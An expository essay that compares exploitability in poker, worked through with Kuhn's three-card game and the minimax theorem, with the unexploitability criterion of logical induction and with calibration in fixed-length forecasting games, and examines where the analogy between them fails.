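# Unexploitable poker strategies and unexploitable beliefs: where the analogy breaks down

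## What "unexploitable" means in poker and for beliefs

A poker strategy is unexploitable if no opponent can beat it on average, even one who knows the strategy in full and has unlimited time to prepare. Philosophers and computer scientists have applied a similar idea to beliefs by treating probabilities as prices. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A set of beliefs is unexploitable if no bettor in some stated class can make unlimited money at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

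The aim of finding an unexploitable strategy guided the first solution of a non-trivial poker game that people play competitively, which Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. For beliefs, the idea has a detailed mathematical form in logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), who set out the theory in *Logical Induction*, call the account that their algorithm gives "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The success in poker may be a reason for a reasoner to aim for unexploitable beliefs, but how strong a reason depends on what "unexploitable" means in each case.

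### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins exactly the chips the other loses. It is also a game of imperfect information, since neither player sees the other's cards.

A strategy in such a game is a complete plan that fixes the probability of each available action in every situation the player can recognise. Situations that differ only in the opponent's hidden card look the same to the player, so the plan has to treat them alike. A strategy is mixed if it randomises between actions and pure if it does not. The mathematics magazine Plus uses two players, Tom and John, to show why randomising makes sense in poker. If Tom bets every bad hand as a bluff, John learns to call. Tom then does better to give up bluffing, so John saves money by folding, and bluffing becomes profitable again. The cycle ends only when both players randomise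 with suitable probabilities.

A best response to an opponent's fixed strategy is a strategy that earns the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but each player's average result is the same in all of them, and this result is called the value of the game for that player. In rock-paper-scissors for one chip a round, the value is zero, and at equilibrium each player throws rock, paper and scissors with probability one third.

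Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the value. Bowling and colleagues define it as the amount by which the strategy's average result against its worst-case opponent lies below the value of the game:

exploitability = value of the game − average result against a best response

A player who always throws rock loses one chip per round to an opponent who always throws paper, so always throwing rock has an exploitability of one chip per round. Choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. In full-size poker, researchers usually measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets at the start of a hand.

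A strategy's exploitability does not depend on the actual opponent. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of one chip per round, even against an opponent who always throws scissors and so loses every round.

### Three-card poker, worked through

Simplified versions of poker are about as old as game theory. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* describes one that Émile Borel discussed in a 1938 book and a similar one that John von Neumann analysed in 1944. The most useful one here is the game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. It has three possible hands, compared with 2,598,960 in real five-card poker, so a patient reader can check every calculation.

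The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player pays an ante of one chip and takes one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the hand, or bets one chip, and the first player then calls or folds. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other player if there was no bet, or two if there was. A player who folds loses the ante.

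Most decisions are easy. A player should never call a bet with the jack, which cannot win, or fold the king, which cannot lose. A second player who holds the queen after a check gains nothing by betting, because a jack will fold and a king will call. The second player still has to decide how often to bluff with the jack after a check and how often to call a bet with the queen. Kuhn found that the unique equilibrium answer is one third of the time for both.

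To see where the third comes from, suppose the second player bluffs with probability b, and the first player holds the queen and checks. The second player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king.

- If the first player folds to any bet, the hand earns 1 − 2b on average against the jack and −1 against the king. The mean of the two is −b.
- If the first player calls any bet, the hand earns 1 + b on average against the jack and −2 against the king. The mean is (b − 1)/2.

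Calling and folding with the queen have equal value only when b is 1/3. If the second player bluffs less than that, folding is better, and if the second player bluffs more, calling is better. In both cases the first player earns more than the −1/3 that the queen is worth when b is 1/3. Similarly, the second player should call with the queen just often enough that a first player holding the jack does equally well by bluffing or not bluffing.

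The table below shows the first player's payoff, in chips, for every sensible line of play against the second player's equilibrium strategy. The second player is equally likely to hold either of the two possible cards, so each average is the mean of the two columns before it.

| First player's card | Line of play | Result against the lower opposing card | Result against the higher opposing card | Average |
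|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | check, then fold | queen: −1 | king: −1 | −1 |
| Jack | bet | queen: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0 | king: −2 | −1 |
| Queen | check, then fold | jack: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 | king: −1 | −1/3 |
| Queen | check, then call | jack: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 | king: −2 | −1/3 |
| Queen | bet | jack: 1 | king: −2 | −1/2 |
| King | check, then call | jack: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 | queen: 1 | 7/6 |
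| King | bet | jack: 1 | queen: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 | 7/6 |

The first player gets each card a third of the time, so the best average possible against this opponent is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18. Kuhn also found a family of strategies for the first player that never average worse than this. The value of the game is therefore −1/18 of a chip per hand to the first player and +1/18 to the second. Kuhn thought it plausible that the disadvantage comes from having to act first.

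Suppose the second player now stops bluffing but changes nothing else. The jack is still worth −1 to the first player. With the king, betting still earns 7/6, while checking now earns only 1, so the first player bets. With the queen, the first player checks. The second player now bets after a check only with the king, so the first player folds to a bet and loses one chip. If the second player has the jack, they check, and the queen wins one chip at the showdown. The first player's average with the queen therefore rises from −1/3 to 0, and their overall average becomes (−1 + 0 + 7/6)/3, or +1/18.

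The second player, who could have guaranteed an average win of 1/18 of a chip per hand, loses 1/18 instead, so the exploitability of never bluffing is 1/9 of a chip per hand. The first player's extra winnings all come from hands where they hold the queen, which are a third of the total and gain them a third of a chip each on average. Bluffing every time is twice as exploitable. Setting b to 1 in the same calculation gives the first player an average win of 1/6 of a chip per hand, which makes the exploitability 2/9.

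A mistake of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. Against the equilibrium, a first player who checks with the queen averages −1/3 whether they fold or call when the opponent bets, so always calling loses nothing. Suppose the first player always checks, then folds the jack to a bet and calls with the queen or king. This player averages exactly −1/18 against the equilibrium, the best possible result. But an opponent who noticed the pattern would stop bluffing and bet only with the king. That opponent would average 3/2 with the king, 0 with the queen and −1 with the jack, or 1/6 of a chip per hand, which is 1/9 more than the second player's equilibrium average of 1/18. Likewise, a second player who never bluffs still earns the full 1/18 against a first player who uses one of Kuhn's equilibria.

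An equilibrium player does not look for opponents' mistakes, and some of those mistakes lose nothing against it. Breaking even against such a player, even over a very long match, is therefore weak evidence that one's own strategy cannot be exploited.

### Beliefs as prices

Betting tests for beliefs start from the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at a person's own odds but together lose money whatever happens. There is an old argument that rational beliefs should not allow one. This standard is too demanding for mathematical claims. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require as much confidence in it as in 1 + 1 = 2. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take sure money from anyone who has not. To be safe from every such bookmaker, a reasoner would have to know every logical truth.

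Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept the betting test but restricted the bettors. Their construction requires three things.

The first is the market, which records the reasoner's beliefs day by day. Each day, every sentence of some formal language has a price between $0 and $1, which a program must be able to compute. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day 40 means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% that day and will both buy and sell shares at that price.

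The deductive process is a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The purpose of assigning probabilities is to give high ones to sentences long before they appear on the list.

A trader is a rule that determines each day's purchases and sales from the prices so far. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, which must have the same truth value. If the sentence costs 50 cents and the double negation 60, the trader buys a tenth of a share in the sentence and sells a tenth of a share in the double negation. The payouts on the two holdings cancel out, and the trader keeps one cent. Garrabrant and colleagues call a trader efficient if a computer can write out its rule for day n in time that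 grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The rule also has to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. The theory would fail without this requirement. For example, a sentence can amount to "my price in this market is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are underpriced; otherwise it is false and they are worthless. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at every possible price. A continuous rule that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

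Many of the sentences a trader holds shares in may never be proved or refuted, so its cash and shares are valued in every world not yet ruled out. A world marks every sentence true or false. The worlds not ruled out on day n are those that respect the meaning of "and", "or" and "not" and make everything on that day's list true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds not ruled out on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a logical inductor that a computer can run.

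In one of their examples, a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the proof reaches the list on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it ever stands to lose, because its nine shares are worth nothing in the worst world not yet ruled out. On day 10 the proof rules out every world in which the sentence is false, so the trader's ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10. Each later purchase adds a guaranteed 50 cents of profit. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing without limit, so it exploits the market.

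This trader exploits the market only because the low price lasts for ever. If the price had risen to a dollar after a million days, the trader would have stopped at a profit of $500,000 and, by the definition, would not have exploited the market.

In the other example, the trader buys shares in two sentences. Neither can be proved, but there is a proof that at least one is true. The market prices one at 20 cents a share and the other at 30, and the trader buys ten shares of each for a total of $5. Before the proof reaches the list, both sentences are false in some worlds, where the trader has lost the $5. Afterwards, at least one sentence is true in every world still in play, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If it can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market, even though neither sentence ever appears on the list and in that sense no share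 ever pays out. The trader has found an inconsistency in the prices, which add up to 50 cents but should add up to at least a dollar.

Unexploitability is thought to test good reasoning, and not just good bookmaking, because some trader can profit from any pattern in the truth of sentences that the reasoner misses and a fast program could spot. Suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging forever between less than 40 cents and more than 60. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, making at least 20 cents a round with less than 40 cents at risk. (The actual proof needs a smoothed version of this trader, since the rule as described is not continuous.) A logical inductor cannot allow such a trading strategy to succeed, so its prices must converge.

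Many other good properties follow in a similar way. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner about logic should have. They designed logical inductors to meet only two of these, computability and approximate inexploitability, and the other ten followed. One of the ten is calibration: events given probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. These ten results are the main evidence in favour of the criterion, and they do not depend on the analogy with poker.

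### The argument from poker to belief

Could poker add evidence of its own? An argument that it does might run like this:

1. Researchers built leading poker programs to keep the worst-case loss as small as possible.
2. This aim produced excellent play.
3. Reasoning with limited knowledge is like playing against an unknown opponent.
4. Therefore the right way to judge a set of beliefs is by the worst loss that a bettor could inflict on someone who held them.

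This analogy is a reconstruction, not one taken from a named author. Garrabrant and colleagues draw their analogies from stock trading and Dutch books. On the poker side, Bowling and colleagues come closest when they note that algorithms related to theirs have found use in "robust decision-making in settings where there is no apparent adversary", with medical decisions as a possible application. But they are describing where a method for choosing actions is useful, and they don't address what makes a belief good.

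The step from the second line to the fourth depends on "produced" being literally true. If the programs played well mainly because their builders had enormous computers, or if another aim would have worked as well, their success is little evidence that worst-case loss is a good standard. Even if "produced" is literally true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the argument is an analogy. Its strength depends on whether reasoning shares the features of poker that make worst-case loss a sensible target.

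The comparison with an unknown opponent has some merit, and Kuhn's small poker game helps show how much. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) call equilibrium strategies "safe" but pessimistic, because they are designed for an opponent who makes no mistakes. They had learning programs play the first seat against six fixed, flawed opponents and try to learn the best response from the hands they saw. Against a typical opponent, a program that estimated how often the opponent bluffed with the jack and called with the queen needed about 200 hands to come close to the best response, while a program that chose among ready-made strategies had still not come close after 900.

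That is slow for a game with three cards, and it is a reason to play safe against an unfamiliar opponent. But the programs did not need the best response to profit. Hoehn and colleagues found that a learner could beat the equilibrium result within a short match, and that about 50 hands of exploration was reasonable for matches of 50 to 400 hands. These results suggest that not knowing the opponent is a reason for caution at the start of a match, but a weaker one with each hand played. The opponents in these experiments never changed their strategies, which made them easier to learn than a person who adapts.

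Critics of the analogy can point to at least four differences. Poker has fixed rules and settles every hand in chips, whereas many beliefs are never settled. A poker player faces an opponent who wants to win those chips and may use any strategy, while the traders in logical induction are hypothetical and must be efficiently computable. Exploitability in poker is an average loss per hand, but exploiting a market takes an endless sequence of days. Exploitability in poker also varies in size, such as a ninth of a chip or a thousandth of a big blind, whereas a given trader either exploits a market or does not.

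## The two existence theorems compared: opponents, horizon and size of the guarantee

Both kinds of unexploitability are achievable, at least in theory. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game, including poker, has a strategy with zero exploitability. For beliefs, Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm whose prices no efficient trader exploits. The proofs work similarly, but their guarantees differ in which opponents they cover, how long they take to become meaningful, and how much a player or reasoner can still lose. The more the guarantees differ, the less success in poker can support the standard for beliefs.

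### The minimax theorem

The theorem applies when each player has a finite number of pure strategies, as in Kuhn's three-card game. For each card, the first player can bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies. The second player has two responses to a check and two to a bet, so there are four combinations for each card and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pure strategies. The game fits into a table of 27 rows and 64 columns, in which each entry is the first player's average result over the possible deals.

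Write A(x, y) for the first player's average result when the players use the mixed strategies x and y. According to the theorem,

max over x of [min over y of A(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of A(x, y)]

The left side is the best the first player can do against an opponent who learns x before choosing y. The right side is what the first player gets if the opponent has to reveal y first. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is −1/18 of a chip in Kuhn's game.

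The two sides can differ if players aren't allowed to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to announce a pure choice loses a chip, and a player who hears the other's choice first wins one, so the two sides are −1 and +1. If players can randomise, both sides are zero, because a player can announce that they will play each option with probability one third and the opponent can't gain from knowing it.

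There is a best reply to any single opponent, but the poker theorem gives one strategy that is safe against all opponents at once. Similarly, it is fairly easy to find prices that prevent one known trader from profiting, but a logical inductor needs a single series of prices that works against every efficient trader, which is harder to find.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has three parts, which they call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

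MarketMaker deals with a single trader. It takes the trader's rule for the day, which gives an order for every possible set of prices, and looks for prices at which the order cannot make money. To show that such prices exist, the proof adjusts every price by the size of the order:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered, cut off at $0 and $1

A sale counts as a negative order. If the trader's rule is continuous, this adjustment is too, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. By that theorem, a continuous map from a cube into itself maps at least one point to itself. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence in the order.

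At a fixed point, the adjustment changes no prices. So for each sentence, the trader either orders no shares, buys when the price is already $1, or sells when the price is already $0. It cannot profit in any of these cases, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

For example, suppose a trader treats 70 cents as the fair price of a sentence and orders 0.7 − p shares at price p. The adjusted price is p + (0.7 − p) = 0.7, so the fixed point is 70 cents, where the trader orders nothing. Now add a second trader that treats 40 cents as fair, and weight the first trader's orders by a half and the second's by a quarter. The combined order is ½(0.7 − p) + ¼(0.4 − p), which is zero when p is 60 cents. At that price the first trader buys a twentieth of a share and the second sells a twentieth. Whatever one trader loses goes to the other, so the market loses nothing.

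A computer may not be able to write down the exact fixed point, so MarketMaker tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough that the trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world. The trader can therefore gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, which adds up to at most one dollar in total.

MarketMaker sets prices without using the list of proved sentences, so denying one trader a profit has little to do with good reasoning by itself. If the only trader bought a share in "1 + 1 = 3" every day at any price, MarketMaker would set the price at a dollar or just below. The trader would never make a meaningful profit, but the market would price a false sentence as almost certainly true.

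Proofs affect the prices through Budgeter, which limits what a trader can lose. Given a budget of b dollars, Budgeter checks the trader's net worth in every world that the proofs so far have not ruled out, and scales down the day's order so that the trader cannot lose more than the rest of its budget in any of them. If the net worth has ever reached −b in one of these worlds, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders. The trader that buys "1 + 1 = 3" soon runs out of money and no longer affects the price.

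Budgeter can also cut off a trader that is right. Suppose again that a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and a proof appears on day 10. With a $1 budget, the trader spends everything in two days and can never buy again, even after the proof shows it was right. With a $5 budget, it never runs out, because it has spent only $4.50 when the proof arrives.

TradingFirm solves this by including a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. It needs a list of all efficient traders, but no general method can tell whether a program will always finish in polynomial time. The list therefore pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and treats a program that overruns its limit as placing no order. Trader number k starts trading on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any given day. TradingFirm multiplies the orders of trader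 k's copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b) and sums the results into one combined order.

The algorithm then runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm every day. No efficient trader can exploit the resulting market. If one did, some copy of it with a large enough budget would do the same, and TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. The other copies could not cancel out these gains, because a copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, which the weights reduce to b × 2^−(k+b), and these amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. TradingFirm would therefore make unlimited gains too, which is impossible because MarketMaker holds TradingFirm's gains below $1.

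### What randomising and continuity each do

The proofs of both theorems use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. John Nash's 1951 proof that every finite game has an equilibrium shifts probability towards actions that would do better, much as MarketMaker's proof shifts prices in the direction of the trader's orders.

To guarantee a fixed point, the set of choices must have no gaps and the map must have no jumps. In poker, pure strategies are separate points, and randomising over them fills the gaps. In the market, prices already cover the whole range from zero to a dollar, but a trader's orders could jump as prices change, so the orders must vary continuously with prices.

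In the market for the earlier sentence, "my price in this market is below 50 cents", suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one share at any other price. The adjustment then moves every price below 50 cents up to a dollar and every other price down to zero, so no price stays put. If the trader instead orders 0.5 − p shares at price p, the fixed point is 50 cents, where the trader orders nothing.

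Garrabrant and colleagues analyze the case where each day brings a new sentence about its own price. If the sentence for day n is "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the prices converge to 80 cents, ending up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side the next one will fall on. To any efficient test, the sentence looks 80% likely to be true. They compare this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim" at ten o'clock tomorrow. Becoming confident that the claim is true makes it false, and becoming confident that it is false makes it true.

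Randomness can even produce continuity. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest one variation in which the market's traders never see the prices and instead sample truth values. A sentence priced at 70 cents would come up true in 70% of the samples. If a trader bought whenever the sample was "true", the average amount it bought would rise continuously with the price.

In poker, randomising gives the player who wants protection an extra option and takes nothing away from the opponent, whereas continuity restricts the opponents. The trader that switches at 50 cents needs very little computation and would beat any market, but the definition excludes it. One defence is that nobody reads a price to infinitely many decimal places, and "Logical Induction" interprets the condition in a similar way. Even so, the poker guarantee holds against every opponent in the game, while a logical inductor is safe only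 because some simple and profitable rules do not count as traders.

### Which opponents each guarantee covers

A poker equilibrium also holds against opponents with unlimited computing power, because the table of strategies already includes every possible opponent, however long the best strategy against the equilibrium would take to find. In Kuhn's game, the second player can stay safe forever by remembering to use a probability of one third in each of the two difficult decisions.

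A logical inductor faces an infinite list of traders, but each must compute its rule for day n in polynomial time. Other limits are possible. Garrabrant and colleagues write in their shorter account that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition", and in the longer one that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, gives "dumber" inductors that run faster.

Some limit on the traders' computing power is necessary, however, and the market must do more computing than any trader can. Suppose a program could compute the market's prices in polynomial time. A trader could run that program to find the day's price for a sentence like "my price today is below 50 cents", and then place an order to buy or sell exactly one share. The order would not depend on the prices, so it would count as continuous, and it would make at least 50 cents. If the trader waited for a proof to settle each sentence before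 trading in another, it would never have more than a dollar at risk, and its gains would grow without limit. So no logical inductor for arithmetic can have prices that are computable in polynomial time.

A poker player at equilibrium doesn't need to know whether the opponent is a beginner or a supercomputer. But a reasoner who wants a logical inductor's guarantee must be able to out-compute every bettor the guarantee covers, and a stronger bettor may win. This weakens the comparison between reasoning and playing against an unknown opponent. It also seriously limits a reasoner with modest resources, since real experts and markets often have more computing power than the people who bet against them.

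The difference in the number of opponents matters less than it seems. An equilibrium strategy in poker loses its guarantee when a third player joins, because two opponents can act in ways that hurt the third. Infinitely many traders don't create this problem, because they deal only with the market and their gains at given prices add up. TradingFirm can therefore merge them into one opponent, whose gain in any given world equals the market's loss, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum. The combined trader can always secure zero by ordering nothing, and MarketMaker can limit its gain on day n to at most 2^−n dollars, so the value of each day's game is effectively zero.

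### Bets that never settle

The definition of exploitation includes a share's value in every world not yet ruled out, so a trader can count as having unlimited gains on bets that never settle and therefore never pay out.

If the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is true, the axioms of Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and they do not refute it either. If a market let the sentence's price sink towards zero, a trader could buy one share when the price first fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. It would spend less than a dollar in total, while the number of its shares would grow without limit. No proof would ever rule out the worlds in which the sentence is true, and in those worlds the total value of the shares would also grow without limit. By the definition, a smoothed version of this trader exploits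 the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that a logical inductor's price for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between zero and a dollar. That seems a sensible way to treat an open question. But if the price converged to zero or a dollar instead, the trader who exploited it would gain only on paper, because the axioms never decide the sentence. The nearest equivalent in poker would be awarding a player the pot for cards that nobody will ever turn over. Poker programs win chips that they actually collect, so their success has no bearing on whether losses on paper are worth avoiding.

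The unsettled bets also make the setting, to some extent, an "open world" rather than a game with fixed rules. The algorithm works for any deductive process and isn't told what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it receives only statements like "#92305 or #19666 is true". Given enough of them, it develops accurate probabilities for claims about arithmetic. They add that the basic statements could just as well describe the bits of a webcam image, in which case the same method would learn to predict the camera's images.

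But much is still fixed in advance. Every possible statement belongs to a language chosen on day one, so the reasoner never faces a possibility that the language cannot express. A program must be able to produce the list of established statements, which is a strong assumption if they describe what a webcam shows. Statements also never leave the list, even though scientific results sometimes turn out to be mistaken. A logical inductor's world is infinite and mostly unknown to the reasoner, but its boundaries are fixed, and in that respect it is closer to an enormous game of poker than to ordinary life.

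### A criterion that no finite record can violate

In poker, an opponent can take advantage of an exploitable strategy from the first hand. If the second player in Kuhn's game never bluffs, a suitable opponent earns an extra ninth of a chip per hand.

The criterion for beliefs has no such starting point. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. If a trader exploits the first market, we can write a second trader whose program contains the first market's prices for the altered days, so that it places the same orders in the second market as the original trader placed in the first. Their profits can differ only because of the altered days, and so only by a fixed amount. Subtracting a fixed amount from an unlimited gain leaves it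 unlimited, so the second trader exploits the second market.

It follows that one could set a logical inductor's price for "1 + 1 = 2" to zero and its price for "1 + 1 = 3" to a dollar for the first billion days, and it would still be a logical inductor. More generally, any computable prices over any finite number of days are the first prices of some logical inductor. No human, and no machine that runs for a finite time, can therefore violate the criterion by what it believes, so the criterion alone cannot be used to distinguish a good reasoner from a bad one.

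A defender can reply that nobody proposes to use an arbitrary logical inductor. The algorithm is much better behaved than the criterion requires, and its proof contains a limit on what each trader can win. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this limit as a separate result, but it follows from two figures in their argument. Let G be the gain, in some world not yet ruled out, of the copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars. TradingFirm's total gain is 2^−(k+b) × G plus the results of all the other copies. The total is below $1, and the other copies lose at most $2 between them. So

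2^−(k+b) × G < 1 + 2, and therefore G < 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars

For trader number 20 with a budget of $1, the limit is 3 × 2^21, or $6,291,456. It covers only the orders the trader places from day 20 onwards, after Budgeter has scaled them down where necessary. If those orders would never have brought the trader close to losing its dollar, Budgeter leaves them unchanged and the limit applies to the original orders.

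This guarantee covers a finite period, and in one way it is stronger than poker's. It limits the trader's winnings in every world not ruled out, whereas exploitability is an average, so an equilibrium player can still lose heavily through bad luck.

The limit on a trader's winnings can be very large. Trader number 20, which is very near the top of the list, might win six million dollars while risking one. If the list ordered programs by length, a 30-bit program would come after about a billion shorter ones, and the limit on its winnings would have more than 300 million digits. Any trader with an interesting strategy would be far longer than 30 bits.

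The limit is this large partly because of the choice of weights. The proof only needs weights with a finite sum, so they don't have to halve with each successive trader. With 1/(k(k+1)) in place of 2^−k, the same reasoning gives a limit of 3 × k(k+1) × 2^b dollars, which is $2,520 for trader number 20 on a one-dollar budget. The order of the list also affects the limit. Under the original weights, trader number 1 can win less than $12 on the same budget, so a designer who knew which patterns to expect could put the matching traders first and learn those patterns at a small loss.

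Not every trader can be near the top of the list, and the algorithm's performance over a realistic period depends on their order. The criterion does not restrict this order. In poker, by contrast, the equilibrium player does not have to guess which opponents are likely.

### Running time and the wait for good prices

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They don't state a running time, because it depends heavily on how one lists the traders and the fractions that MarketMaker tries. They expect faster algorithms to take more days to reach good prices, but leave the exact form of this trade-off as an open problem.

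For every logical inductor for arithmetic, the price of a provable sentence eventually rises above 99 cents, or any other level below a dollar, and stays there. But no program can calculate deadlines for this that are correct for every provable sentence. If one could, a program could also decide whether any given sentence is provable, which logicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible. It would search for a proof while checking whether the price missed the deadlines for 90 cents, 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on. If the sentence were provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were unprovable, its price would settle below a dollar and so eventually miss one of the deadlines.

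The same problem affects the most attractive feature of logical inductors, their ability to learn faster than proofs arrive. Suppose a fast program can write out an endless series of theorems whose proofs get rapidly longer, so that the first takes a day to prove, the second ten days and the third a hundred. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that as n grows, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches a dollar, though its proof appears much later. The result guarantees that the reasoner learns the pattern after some finite number of days, but doesn't indicate how many.

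The theory still has value despite these limits. *Logical Induction* compares it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run. Solomonoff's idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning, and the paper expresses the hope that logical induction will prove useful in a similar way. For now, its guarantees hold only in the limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on problems in the field, presents logical induction with its original criterion, which has no time limit and no figure for the size of the loss. Some forecasting guarantees do have explicit error rates, but they apply to a different kind of game, in which the forecaster makes one prediction per round and soon learns the outcome.

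### Loss per hand and total loss

Even if poker players and reasoners faced the same opponents, a good result on one measure would not imply a good result on the other, because exploitability measures the average loss per hand, while the criterion for beliefs concerns only whether the total loss is bounded.

The strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, or just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years, would play about 61 million hands. Against a perfect opponent, the strategy would lose about 60,000 big blinds on average over those hands. The standard deviation of that total would be about 39,000 big blinds, using Bowling and colleagues' figure of five big blinds for a single hand. In roughly one lifetime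 out of sixteen, the perfect opponent would finish no better than even. The loss is negligible in the sense that a lifetime of results could easily be too little to detect it.

If play never ends, however, the same loss grows without limit. The table compares it with that of a player who loses one big blind on each of the first million hands and nothing after that.

| Hands played | Total loss at a steady 0.986 mbb/g (big blinds) | Total loss with early losses only (big blinds) | Average loss with early losses only (mbb/g) |
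|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.986 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 986 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 986,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 986 million | 1 million | 0.001 |

Judged by loss per hand, as is standard in poker, the player with the steady loss is nearly perfect, and the other plays very badly for longer than a human lifetime. The ranking reverses if the only requirement is that total losses stay below some fixed limit, because a steady loss eventually exceeds any limit. The steady loser's total becomes the larger of the two after about a billion hands.

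A market can fail in the same way through a tiny error, such as pricing a proved sentence at 99.9 cents forever. The trader's gains do not have to be steady. A trader that made a dollar on the first day, half a dollar on the second, a third of a dollar on the third and so on would have only about $14.39 after a million days. Its average daily gain would shrink towards zero, but its total would grow without limit, so it too would exploit the market.

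The criterion for beliefs requires nothing over any finite period, though over an infinite future it is stricter than a requirement that average losses vanish. An exact equilibrium in poker doesn't have this problem, because its average loss relative to the value of the game is zero after any number of hands. But for games of the size people play in practice, researchers have to settle for approximate solutions, and they aimed for and achieved a small average loss. Their success supports keeping the loss per decision small over a realistic number of decisions. It gives little support to a standard that rules out losing a thousandth of a big blind per hand forever but allows a million hands of terrible play.

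## Forecasting games of fixed length, and the forecaster who knows nothing

Some differences between poker and logical induction arise because logical induction runs forever and involves infinitely many traders. These differences have little to do with belief itself. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day for three years plays a game much closer to poker, because the number of rounds is finite, each outcome is known soon after the forecast, and the error can be calculated.

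Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that such a forecaster can stay calibrated whatever the weather does. A short proof of their result uses the minimax theorem, which also guarantees that an unexploitable poker strategy exists. But the same reasoning shows that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass a very wide class of tests of forecasting skill.

### Calibration as a betting game

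*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) describes a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". On each of T days, the forecaster picks a probability from N allowed values, and the rainmaker picks rain or no rain without seeing that day's forecast. Both remember everything that has happened and can randomise. If N is 10, the allowed forecasts are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%.

The calibration error compares the number of rainy days after each forecast d with the number that the forecast implied:

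calibration error = (1/T) × sum over d of |rainy days with forecast d − d × days with forecast d|

If the forecaster said 75% on 100 days and it rained on 60 of them, those days add |60 − 75| = 15 to the sum.

The sum is also the most that a trader could have won from the forecaster by following a fixed rule at each price. The trader deals in one ticket a day at the forecast price, and the ticket pays a dollar if it rains. For each price, the trader has decided in advance either always to buy or always to sell. In the example, a trader who sold at 75 cents took in $75 and paid out $60. With ten allowed prices there are 2^10 = 1,024 such traders, and none of them can win more per day, on average, than the calibration error. The calibration error is close to exploitability in poker, since it measures the forecaster's loss per round against the most successful of a fixed set of opponents.

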